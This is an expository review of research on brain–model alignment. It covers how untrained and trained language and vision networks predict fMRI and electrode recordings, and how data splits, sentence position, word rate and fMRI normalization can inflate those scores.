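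Aggregation helps explain why random word vectors failed here but did so well for Pasquiou and colleagues. Because fMRI signals are slow, Pasquiou and colleagues spread each word's vector over several seconds before fitting the regression. This matched each brain image with a blend of recent words, whichever model supplied the vectors. When researchers represent a whole sentence by its last token, that token's vector reflects the earlier words only if the network has combined them.

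It may also explain why initialization affects how well an untrained model predicts brain activity. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) tested two untrained versions of GPT-2. The version with the standard initialization from the software library Hugging Face predicted fMRI responses. The other, with all its weights drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, scored about zero. The standard initialization sets the multipliers in layer normalization to 1, while the alternative made them tiny, like its other weights. Tiny multipliers would shrink what attention collects from earlier words and leave little besides the last token.

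### Half the score on new topics

The same group ran a stricter test in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), using eight models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they tested 34 of the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) released by Pythia's developers, from the untrained network to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. They scored each checkpoint on five datasets: the three that Schrimpf and colleagues used, Tuckute2024, and Narratives, a set of brain recordings of people listening to spoken stories.

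Two changes made the scores harder to inflate. The regression received only 128 units from each network, chosen with the same contrast between sentences and nonsense words. It therefore had the same number of inputs for small and large models, and fewer inputs overall. The researchers also held out whole topics or stories for testing. A shuffled split can put a sentence about accordions in the test data and its neighbors from the same passage in the training data.

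On Pereira2018, holding out topics cut the trained models' raw scores in half. Untrained models' scores fell by more than half but were still about 50 percent of the trained models' scores, a smaller share than when topics were not held out. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the untrained models' remaining performance reflects simple properties such as sentence length and position.

In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues again tested the components of a single untrained block. Networks that combine tokens, including recurrent networks, transformers and a plain average, scored higher than networks that see only the last token. The best combination was attention with positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Their 2024 study had found that positional encoding did not help. The kind of encoding may explain the difference. In the 2025 study, a transformer that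 adds a position vector to each token scored higher than one with rotary encoding, which only changes how strongly tokens attend to each other. With small random weights, attention is nearly even, so rotary encoding has little effect, whereas an added vector puts position directly into the representation. That vector is useful to a regression, but it is weak evidence that a network is brain-like.

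### What changes during training

The other half of the score develops early in training. Across the checkpoints, alignment stays at the untrained level for roughly the first 128 million tokens. It then climbs steeply, peaks at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training, and stays level or declines slightly after that. Models of very different sizes follow nearly the same curve. As a control, AlKhamissi and colleagues also predicted activity in V1, an early visual region, while people read the sentences. Those scores hardly changed during training, so the rise was not a general improvement in predicting brain activity.

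Results from other models agree. SmolLM2-360M had an average alignment of 0.50 at 250 billion tokens, its earliest available checkpoint, and 0.54 at 4 trillion. (Scores varied widely between benchmarks. At the first checkpoint, the model scored 1.00 on Pereira2018 and 0.04 on Narratives.) Hosseini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on collections of 1 million to 1 billion words and found that 100 million words, which they note is about as much language as a child hears by age ten, were enough for nearly the maximum score on fMRI data. However, the model went through those words many times, for a total of about 1.9 billion tokens, which is well into the steep part of the Pythia curve.

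To find out what models learn in that period, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the curve with two kinds of ability. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet are here" is grammatical and "the keys to the cabinet is here" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to deal with the world, which takes factual knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. They measured formal competence with two grammar benchmarks and functional competence with six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

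Formal competence rose early and leveled off, much like brain alignment, while functional competence rose later and kept improving. Across checkpoints, benchmark scores for formal competence predicted brain alignment significantly better than those for functional competence. The researchers conclude that the language network mainly encodes linguistic form, which fits evidence that people with damage to these regions can lose language but still reason.

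This is suggestive, but any ability that models acquire early and then stop improving at would match the curve about as well. The comparison is also harder to interpret at the start of training, because untrained models scored above chance on the formal benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues count this as further support for their view. But a network with random weights knows no English grammar, so it is more likely picking up superficial differences between the paired sentences, for instance by preferring the one with fewer tokens.

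Alignment rises somewhat before benchmark scores do, and this order is also open to interpretation. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), which also followed Pythia models through training, suggests that brain-like representations may be a precursor to better performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues raise the more mundane possibility that benchmarks, which mark each answer right or wrong, can miss gradual progress that shows up in correlations with brain data.

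The curve also weakens another conclusion from 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues' argument that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. They had found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). In the Pythia models, this relationship was strong up to about 2 billion tokens and then faded, as the models kept improving at prediction but not at matching the brain. Pasquiou and colleagues found no consistent relationship across their models. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models match the brain because they capture a wide variety of linguistic features, regardless of the task they learned those features from.

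### Does it matter what a model reads?

If the training increment reflects learning about language, it should depend on the training text. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, tested this by training 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model. Five were trained on simple English stories and 20 on computer code in four forms, from Python to machine code. Three more copies were left untrained, with random weights. All the copies used the same tokenizer. Parra averaged the scores over all 12 layers to avoid picking a favorable layer after the fact. The table gives raw correlations, and the last column treats chance as zero.

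| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English stories | Untrained share for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 52% |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | 84% |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 103% |

On the first two datasets, training on English raised brain scores clearly more than training on code, which barely changed them. Most of a code model's positive brain score was therefore present before training. On the other two datasets, English had no reliable advantage. For the same models, the untrained network's share of the score ranges from about half to all of it depending on the dataset, so "about half" does not hold for language models in general. The difference between English-trained and random-weight networks was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the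 test was weak because it included only three random networks, and every English model did beat every random one on the first two datasets.

Parra also tested which features of the English text were responsible for the alignment. Shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered the Pereira2018 score by only 0.004 after 500 million tokens, which is within the noise. This is some evidence against the idea that learning grammar drives alignment, since much of English grammar is word order. In another version, Parra replaced every content word in the stories with its own made-up word. Models trained on this version scored 0.115, compared with 0.107 for those trained on the ordinary English version. These experiments used three models per condition and stopped long before the 8 billion tokens at which Pythia's alignment peaks, so they could have missed small effects or later ones.

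A comparison across languages gives larger differences. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). They fitted regressions for seven language models and tested them on held-out runs. The key comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90 percent English, and Baichuan2-7B, which has the same size and architecture but was trained on text that was an estimated 55 percent Chinese.

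LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.85 of the noise ceiling for English, 0.70 for French and 0.50 for Chinese. Baichuan2-7B scored 0.85 for Chinese, 0.59 for English and 0.54 for French. The order of English and Chinese reverses between the two models, although they have the same architecture. (According to the paper's abstract, Baichuan2 aligns worst with English, but its lowest score is for French.) XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for all three languages.

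Architecture alone cannot produce that reversal, but the tokenizer could contribute to it. LLaMA-2 breaks the average Chinese word into 3.8 tokens and Baichuan2 into 1.6, and this would be true even if both networks had random weights. Guo and colleagues did not test untrained versions, so the effects of tokenizer and training cannot be separated in their Chinese results. The English results are less affected by this problem because the two tokenizers split English almost identically, at 1.3 and 1.4 tokens per word, yet the scores are 0.85 and 0.59. The two models' training data may also differ in quality, and each language was recorded at a different site. The site could shift the scores for a whole language, but it would not easily make two models rank the languages in opposite orders.

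Learning about a particular language therefore appears to matter a lot for this kind of data. It is less clear whether the models need to learn anything sophisticated. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, analyzed the same recordings with BERT models and with FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's context-sensitive representations did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors. Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores largely reflect stable information about word meanings. Parra's results with made-up words suggest otherwise, since a model that had never encountered the content words it was tested on did just as well as one that had.

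## Sentence position, word rate and data splits in language brain scores

Brain scores for untrained language models might reflect simple properties of the text rather than the models' architecture. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this by reanalyzing the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used in 2021. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) focused on Pereira2018, the fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 45 models. They concluded that the position of a sentence or word and the number of words in each sample explain the untrained scores on these datasets.

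### Why shuffled splits inflate scores

Brain recordings are temporally autocorrelated, meaning measurements taken close together in time resemble each other more than those taken far apart. This is partly because neighboring sentences usually share a topic, but attention, alertness and blood flow also change slowly, whatever the person is reading.

In Pereira2018, people read passages of three or four sentences, with a new sentence every eight seconds. A shuffled split can put the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage in the training data and the second in the test data. Suppose a voxel was unusually active throughout a passage about accordions. A regression can learn from the three training sentences that representations from this passage go with high activity, and then correctly predict high activity for the second. This can happen whether the topic or the reader's alertness caused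 the activity, as long as the model gives sentences from the same passage similar representations.

A contiguous split prevents this by holding out the whole accordion passage, so the regression has to predict responses to it after being fitted only to other passages.

To measure how much this matters, the group built a model that contains no linguistic information, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). It starts from a table with one row and one column per sentence, with a 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and 0 everywhere else. A smoothing filter then spreads each 1 into the columns of neighboring sentences in the same passage, so that sentences from the same passage have overlapping representations and sentences from different passages have perpendicular ones.

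Under shuffled splits, OASM roughly matched or outperformed trained GPT2-XL at predicting brain activity on all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL was never significantly better, whether they used ordinary or ridge regression, and whether they represented each sample by the last token's vector, the average of its token vectors or their sum. To keep the comparison fair, they tried 48 widths for OASM's smoothing filter, one for each GPT2-XL layer they tried.

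Under contiguous splits, OASM must score zero because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the training data. The regression learns nothing about those columns, so it predicts the average response for every sentence in the passage. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero.

Some of the brain activity that OASM predicts under shuffled splits is probably a response to language, because sentences in a passage share vocabulary and subject matter. A shuffled split cannot separate this response from slow changes in the recording.

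### Conclusions that depended on the split

Shuffling raises some scores more than others, so it can distort comparisons between models. On Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best under shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best under contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. A researcher who used a shuffled split to find the most brain-like layer would have tended to pick one with among the lowest scores under contiguous splits.

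The link between how well a model predicts the next word and its brain score also depended on the split. Under contiguous splits, with the best way of combining tokens for each model, the link was significant only when the comparison included static word vectors such as GloVe, which do poorly on both measures. Among models that use context, it was not significant on any of the three datasets. Evidence from other datasets is mixed but leans towards a link, and Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with longer stories and more data often find one.

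They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. The eight include the 2021 study, the work by Hosseini and colleagues on child-sized training sets, and the 2024 paper that introduced the untrained network SUMA. This makes the result on child-sized training sets harder to interpret. If a model that has read no text can match fully trained GPT2-XL under shuffled splits, a high score after training on 100 million words is weak evidence that a model learned what a child learns.

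Only one of 28 language studies on other brain datasets used shuffled splits. Pasquiou and colleagues used contiguous splits, so this problem does not affect their scores for untrained networks.

### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of recognizing a passage, but untrained models still score above zero. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline, PWR, from positional signals and word rate. Unlike OASM, PWR can generalize to new passages, because positions such as "second sentence" occur in every passage.

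The features in the PWR baseline differ by dataset. Pereira2018 has 10 participants across two experiments, with 168 passages and 627 sentences. The baseline represents each sentence with five numbers: four for its place in the passage, smoothed so that neighboring places get similar values, and one for its word count. In Fedorenko2016, five patients read 52 eight-word sentences one word at a time, and the baseline represents each word with nine numbers, all encoding its place in the sentence. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories while a scanner took an image every two seconds. The baseline consists of signals that rise at the start of a story and then level off, plus the number of words in each two-second stretch.

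The researchers fitted ridge regressions and chose the penalty on large weights using only the training data. When they combined PWR with a language model, they gave each its own penalty. With a single penalty, PWR's five simple numbers could have had little influence on the fit compared with the model's 1,600 activations.

They then used variance partitioning to measure how much of a model's score the baseline could account for. Let R² be the fraction of variance in held-out brain activity that a regression explains, compared with always predicting the training average. The share of a language model's explained variance that the baseline accounts for is

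Ω = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the baseline) / (R² of the language model).

For example, suppose a language model alone explains 4 percent of the variance, the baseline alone explains 3 percent, and the two together explain 4.4 percent. The language model adds 1.4 percentage points to the baseline, or 35 percent of its own score, so Ω is 65 percent. Any variance that both can explain is counted as the baseline's.

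The table gives the main results. The OASM row uses shuffled splits, and the other rows use contiguous splits.

| Measure | Pereira2018 | Fedorenko2016 | Blank2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording sites | 13,553 voxels | 97 electrodes | 60 regions |
| Share of trained GPT2-XL explained by OASM | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Share of untrained GPT2-XL explained by PWR | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |
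| Share of trained GPT2-XL explained by simple features | over 85% | over 80% | nearly 100% |
| Sites where trained GPT2-XL adds to simple features | 3.4% | 4.7% | none |

(In the last two rows, the simple features are PWR and GloVe for Pereira2018 and PWR alone for the other two datasets.)

PWR predicted brain activity about as well as untrained GPT2-XL on all three datasets. Adding the untrained network to PWR did not significantly improve prediction in any voxel, electrode or region. The errors of neighboring samples are correlated, which makes false positives more likely, so the lack of a significant improvement is more convincing.

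The Blank2014 result is weak evidence, however, because there was almost no predictive performance to explain. In the 2024 analysis, even trained GPT2-XL did not significantly beat the training average in any of the 60 regions after correction for multiple tests. Ω is unstable when a model's R² is close to zero, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### How an untrained transformer records length and position

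Feghhi and colleagues identify two ways in which the activations of an untrained GPT-2 come to reflect sentence length and position.

Sentence length enters through the network's activation function, GELU. It computes f(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Like a ReLU, it passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. With random weights, the inputs to this function average about zero, but the outputs do not. If z has a standard normal distribution with density φ, integration by parts gives

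E[zΦ(z)] = ∫ φ(z)² dz = 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.28.

The hidden units therefore have a positive average for every token. The next set of random weights converts this average into a fixed vector, which the residual connection adds to the token's representation. If researchers sum the token vectors to represent a sentence, the sum contains one copy of the fixed vector for each token. The parts that differ from token to token point in many directions and partly cancel, so a regression can estimate the sentence's length from how far the sum extends along the fixed vector.

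Position affects GPT-2's representations more directly, because the model adds a separate vector to each token for its place in the text. Before training these vectors are random, but the thirtieth token of every passage gets the same one. Each sentence in Pereira2018 enters the network after the earlier sentences of its passage, so third sentences tend to cover similar ranges of positions. The sums of their token vectors therefore include many of the same position vectors, which makes the sums similar whatever the sentences are about.

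The best-scoring layers support this explanation. Feghhi and colleagues tested ten random draws of GPT2-XL's weights on the larger Pereira2018 experiment, which has 384 sentences and in which sentence position was especially important. For six of the draws, the best layer was the input layer, which holds only the random word and position vectors, before attention combines any tokens. In the smaller experiment, with 243 sentences, length mattered more, and the best layer was the first or second after the input for nine of the ten draws.

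Word rate can predict activity in the brain's language regions because more words in the same four seconds mean more language to process. Sentence position can predict it too. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. The original study reported that rise as a main finding about language, so position in this dataset isn't just a recording artifact. In Pereira2018, certain kinds of information may also tend to come first in a passage. Hadidi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain responses reflect position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

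In either case, the untrained network's score is weak evidence about its architecture. A network can predict the brain's response to the eighth word of a sentence just by encoding the word's position, even if the brain is doing something sophisticated at that point.

### The case for architecture, reconsidered

AlKhamissi and colleagues, who proposed SUMA as a model of the human language system, responded to the 2024 preprint in a paper the same year. They repeated its controls on Pereira2018 and found that sentence length and position predicted only a small portion of the variance compared with the models they tested.

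Different splits could explain the disagreement. Hadidi and colleagues list the SUMA paper among those that used shuffled splits. Length and position gain nothing from shuffling, because the second sentence about accordions has the same position as the second sentence of every other passage. An untrained transformer can gain a lot, because attention mixes in earlier sentences from the passage and makes its representations of neighboring sentences similar. Length and position would then look weak next to untrained networks even if they explained everything that generalizes to new passages.

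The 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues avoids this problem by holding out whole topics. This split is stricter than the one Hadidi and colleagues used, which kept other passages on the same topic in the training data. Untrained models still reached about half of the trained models' scores. But sentence position and length also carry over to new topics, so both explanations predict that untrained models will keep some of their score.

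The same study's tests of individual components are also ambiguous. Positional encoding helped, as expected if position matters, but so did averaging the token vectors. A sum of token vectors grows as tokens are added, which makes length easy to read from it. Averaging removes that growth, so the average may carry other information, perhaps about which words occurred.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models given the real sentences scored higher than trained models given random tokens, which lends some support to the architectural account. But this comparison changes both the weights and the text. A cleaner test would give the untrained models random tokens while keeping each sentence's length and position. The 2024 study ran a test of this kind on Fedorenko2016, and untrained models still did well, which fits the position account.

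To test whether an untrained network predicts brain responses better than sentence position and word rate alone, researchers would need to fit three regressions with whole topics or stories held out: one on position and word rate, one on the untrained network, and one on both together. If the combined regression beats the one on position and word rate, the network adds predictive information. Hadidi and colleagues ran this analysis for untrained GPT2-XL on three datasets and found no improvement. The question remains open for SUMA, which was built to score well without training, and for the newer datasets, Tuckute2024 and Narratives.

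Tuckute2024 would be especially informative because its sentences stand alone, so position in a passage can't explain the scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found that untrained GPT-2 networks of four sizes scored 51 to 72 percent as high as the trained versions on this dataset. The number of tokens might explain these scores, since it partly reflects how rare the words are. A fair baseline for Tuckute2024 should therefore include word frequency as well as length.

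### What remains for trained models

The simple features explain less of what trained models predict. For Pereira2018, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity and calculated at each step how much of the variance explained by trained GPT2-XL the features also explained.

| Features included so far | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
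| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Static word vectors, which give "mouse" the same vector whether it means an animal or a computer device, make the largest difference in the first experiment. The word-sense vectors distinguish the two meanings. To represent sentence structure, the researchers replaced each sentence's content words with others of the same grammatical type, ran 100 such variants through GPT2-XL and averaged the results.

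The sense and structure features together added less than 10 percentage points in each experiment. Most of what GPT2-XL predicts beyond length and position on this dataset is therefore also available from a much simpler system, although training may still be important because that system's static word vectors are learned from text. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from audiobook recordings.

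The 2026 study got similar results with GloVe, and with three other language models, RoBERTa-Large, Llama and RWKV. For two of the three ways of combining tokens, GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity in Pereira2018 significantly better than PWR and GloVe together.

Even the contribution of word meaning is hard to isolate in these data. On Pereira2018, PWR accounts for about 55 percent of the variance that GloVe explains and over 80 percent of the variance that the sentence-structure features explain. Longer sentences contain more words, and vocabulary and grammar may vary with a sentence's position in the passage. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to showing which linguistic features make language models predictive.

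They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and say they have not shown that the whole field has failed. These recordings are small by current standards, which can put a model with thousands of activations at a disadvantage against one with five numbers. The stories in Blank2014 also contain deliberately complex and unusual sentences. Many newer studies record each person's brain activity during hours of ordinary storytelling, and the gap between simple features and language models could be much larger in those studies.

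### Making models worse at predicting the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. This tested whether brain scores reflect only superficial properties of text. If they do, lowering them should do little harm to a language model.

Each model had a second output trained to predict fMRI responses from the model's representations. During training, a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the learning signal that this output sent back into the model. As a result, the rest of the model learned to remove the information that the output needed to predict the responses. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Control models went through the same procedure with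 the brain images in scrambled order, so the images no longer matched the text.

The researchers then trained probes on both sets of models for more than 200 tests of syntax, word meaning, reasoning and other linguistic properties. They compared only pairs in which the brain score had dropped significantly and word prediction had not. Overall, the control models scored higher in significantly more comparisons than the models that predicted the brain poorly. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the Moth stories, where the procedure had lowered brain scores less. Averaged across models and datasets, no single area, such as syntax, showed a significant difference.

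The researchers also fine-tuned models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the control models in every setting but did worse than the original models in some.

This is good evidence that some of the information that predicts brain recordings is also used by linguistic probes, but it doesn't show that the information is especially brain-like. Gradient reversal removes whatever helps predict the recordings, which could include word meanings, sentence position and word rate. It removed nothing comparable from the control models, because scrambled images have no consistent relation to the text. A closer control would remove another property of the text that is equally easy to predict, without using brain data, and check whether probe performance drops as much.

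### Protein models and a stricter audit

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences instead of text. The protein models were trained to fill in missing parts of the sequences, the same kind of task that BERT performs on text. On the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018, they had brain scores of at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring language model.

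This suggests that training on just any kind of sequence is not enough. But the study had no untrained networks, so it cannot show how much of the language models' scores came from training. The protein models' vocabulary consists of amino acids, so they may have lost much of the English text before their learned weights had any effect. Parra also represented each sentence in the protein models and the BERT-type models by a single special token. Sentence length does not build up in that token as it does in a sum, which may partly explain why the protein models did not get the scores that untrained GPT-2 gets from simple features.

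Parra also found that setting trained models' positional encodings to zero lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4. The drop could mean that word order matters for matching the brain, that the scores depended on position itself, or that removing a component the models had learned to rely on disrupted the rest of their processing.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used the most demanding controls, on electrical and magnetic brain recordings of people following natural speech in three other datasets. A model had to beat both a baseline of simple features and the best of several harder controls, including random features with the same number of dimensions, random features with the same autocorrelation, and the model's own features shifted in time. Further tests compared patterns across brain sites, removed particular kinds of information from the model, and measured the results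 against the reliability of the recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, and Jia classifies all of them as explained by the controls.

Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data to check that the tests could succeed, and the signal passed every stage. In one dataset, patterns from one recording session also matched those from another. The overall result stayed the same when Jia left out any one type of control.

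The audit is weaker evidence against language models than that total suggests. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons at the prediction stage gave a positive correlation between the language model's predictions and the recordings, so in most cases the controls had no successful prediction to explain. GPT2-XL, by contrast, clearly does predict activity in Pereira2018. Some of the controls, such as features from text with its words reordered, also keep much of the linguistic information, so a model that fails to beat them may still contain that information. Jia limits the result to the processed data and model features in the analysis, and does not claim that language models can never align with brains.

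## Untrained vision networks and the visual cortex

An untrained vision network starts from pixels, and photographs that look alike to people often have similarities at the pixel level. An untrained language model starts from arbitrary token vectors, which give random weights less similarity to preserve. How well an untrained vision network matches the visual system depends on which part researchers compare it with.

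Visual information reaches the cortex mainly at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. Activity then moves forward through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which is important for recognizing objects. A V1 neuron responds to contrast and edges in one small patch of the visual field. IT neurons respond to larger regions and more complex features, and two photographs of dogs can evoke similar activity there even when their pixels differ. Human fMRI studies often include the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later area that responds strongly to objects. Shallow layers of vision models tend to match early visual areas best, and deep layers tend to match later ones. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) confirmed this pattern for people viewing natural scenes.

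Even a random filter responds to local contrast, so an untrained network might match V1. Matching IT should be harder, to the extent that IT groups images by properties that aren't apparent from their pixels.

### The random network that beat AlexNet

An early result didn't fit this expectation. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) used RSA to compare several networks with activity in the IT cortex of 15 adults who viewed 92 images. The benchmark was AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. A variant of AlexNet with random weights matched IT significantly better than the benchmark in four of seven layers. Training the variant, with or without labels, made four of its five convolutional layers match IT less well.

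The variant's first step was a fixed, hand-designed edge filter that removed color and increased local contrast. Standard AlexNet has no such filter, and training improved its match to IT in every layer but the first. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that the filter explains the result, because a hand-made edge detector had matched IT much worse than trained AlexNet in earlier work. However, that earlier finding was for an edge detector alone and may not apply to one followed by several random convolutional layers.

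The random variant also had no advantage in the last two layers, which are the natural ones to compare with IT. There it did not differ significantly from trained AlexNet or from its own trained versions, and no network reached the noise ceiling. The result is surprising but weak evidence that random weights capture what is distinctive about IT.

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested how well nine architectures, before and after training, predicted responses in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex to 62 object images. They concluded that all nine predict IT well once trained and fitted to the brain data.

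### Wider random networks

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) made a broader case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built dozens of untrained fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks. In each kind, they increased the number of random features in the last layer by orders of magnitude. The best convolutional networks combined this widening with spatial pooling, so they encoded less detail about where a pattern was and more about which pattern it was.

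The researchers fitted linear maps from the networks' features to recordings of single neurons in macaque areas V4 and IT, and to the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large set of fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs.

Widening helped all three architectures, but ScienceBlog reports that it helped the convolutional networks far more. Some of them rivaled a trained AlexNet at predicting monkey IT. In the human data, the best ones came close to AlexNet in early visual areas but scored only about 70 percent as high in later areas of the object-recognition pathway.

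Adding random features helps because the regression comes to depend less on which filters were drawn and, with very many features, mostly on the architecture's built-in rule for how similar two images are. The convolutional rule partly ignores position, and it is apparently closer than a pixel-by-pixel comparison to the rule that governs responses in visual cortex.

Two further tests fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the ReLU functions, performance dropped sharply and widening no longer helped. Without a nonlinearity, convolution and averaging can produce only weighted sums of pixels, and adding more of these sums soon gives the regression no new information. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a patch, performance also fell and the gains from widening shrank. A much smaller number of principal components (the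 main directions of variation among the features) retained much of the predictive power, so feature count alone was not responsible for the performance.

The 70 percent figure compares wide random networks with a trained AlexNet, which has a different architecture, so it isn't an untrained share as defined earlier. If training one of the wide networks raised its score above AlexNet's, the untrained share would be lower than 70 percent. AlexNet is also an old network, so a network that matches it may still fall short of the best that training can achieve.

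The results for untrained networks also depended on data. The researchers fitted the linear maps to the brain recordings, and the "best" network was the best of many candidates. In an accompanying commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude modestly that structure alone "can help to explain" why brains and models align. (An inductive bias is a preference a system has for some solutions over others before it sees any data.) Kazemian and colleagues do not claim that the cortex is a bank of random features.

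### An advantage at V1 that depended on normalization

A stronger claim is that random weights can match the visual cortex better than trained weights in the same architecture. Leutenegger reported this for V1 in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (April 2026). The network was small, with three convolutional blocks, and the training set had 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. One version learned by backpropagation, the standard training method, which calculates each weight's contribution to the error. Others used one of three learning rules that are more biologically plausible, and one had random weights. Leutenegger used RSA to compare all of them with fMRI recordings of three people viewing 720 object photographs.

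| Area | Random weights | Backpropagation | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| LOC | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

(Agreement is the average correlation between one person's dissimilarity table and the mean table of the other two. It is a lower bound on the noise ceiling.)

The random network's correlation was higher than the trained network's in V1 and lower in LOC, which looks like the expected division between early and late areas. But all the correlations are tiny, partly because each person saw each of these photographs only once.

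Batch normalization complicated the comparison. This step rescales each channel (the output of one filter) using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so the step does almost nothing. Leutenegger therefore ran images through the random network to collect averages without changing any weights. With averages collected at the resolution of the test photographs, the random network still scored higher than the trained one. But in a later analysis of one participant, using averages collected at 32 pixels changed the random network's RSA score by 0.047, more than its lead over the trained network.

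In August, Leutenegger (2026) showed in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that the V1 advantage also depended on image resolution. It disappeared when the networks received the photographs at 32 pixels, the size of their training images, and grew steadily up to 224 pixels, the size used in the April study.

The main explanation came in November, when *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained networks' advantage to how researchers normalize the fMRI data. The April paper now carries a note that its central result is not robust.

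The problem arises because some voxels respond strongly to nearly every image and others respond weakly. Each image's response pattern is then a shared profile, scaled by how strongly the image drives V1, plus a part specific to that image. Suppose the profile and the specific parts vary equally across voxels, and the specific parts of different images are unrelated. For two images with strengths g and h, the correlation between their patterns is

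gh / √((g² + 1)(h² + 1)).

Two images with a strength of 2 correlate at 0.8, two with a strength of 0.5 correlate at 0.2, and a pair with one image of each strength correlates at 0.4. The dissimilarity table therefore has plenty of structure, even though the images share only the profile. In V1, response strength partly tracks an image's contrast.

A network's channels also differ in average activation, which gives its dissimilarity table the same kind of structure. In NSD, a table built only from response strength correlated at 0.56 with the random network's table, 0.21 with the trained network's, and 0.88 with the brain's. The two networks matched the strength of V1's response to individual images about equally well. The random network's table therefore matched the brain's better because response strength, which dominated the brain's table, shaped the random network's table more than the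 trained network's.

Subtracting each voxel's average response removes the shared profile. The next table gives the random network's RSA score at V1 minus the trained network's, using single presentations of each image.

| Images | fMRI data not normalized | Normalized over all sessions | Normalized within each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 object photographs, 3 people | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
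| 100 other object photographs, same people | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| 515 natural scenes (NSD), 8 people | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

The April study normalized over all sessions, but each person had seen all 720 photographs in a single session, so that session's profile remained in the data. Leutenegger predicted that leaving NSD unnormalized would give the random network an advantage. It did in all eight people, and removing response strength from both tables changed the difference from +0.116 to −0.009.

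It remains unexplained why the random network still leads by 0.023 on the 720 photographs when RSA uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which ignores a shared profile. The network has no such lead in NSD.

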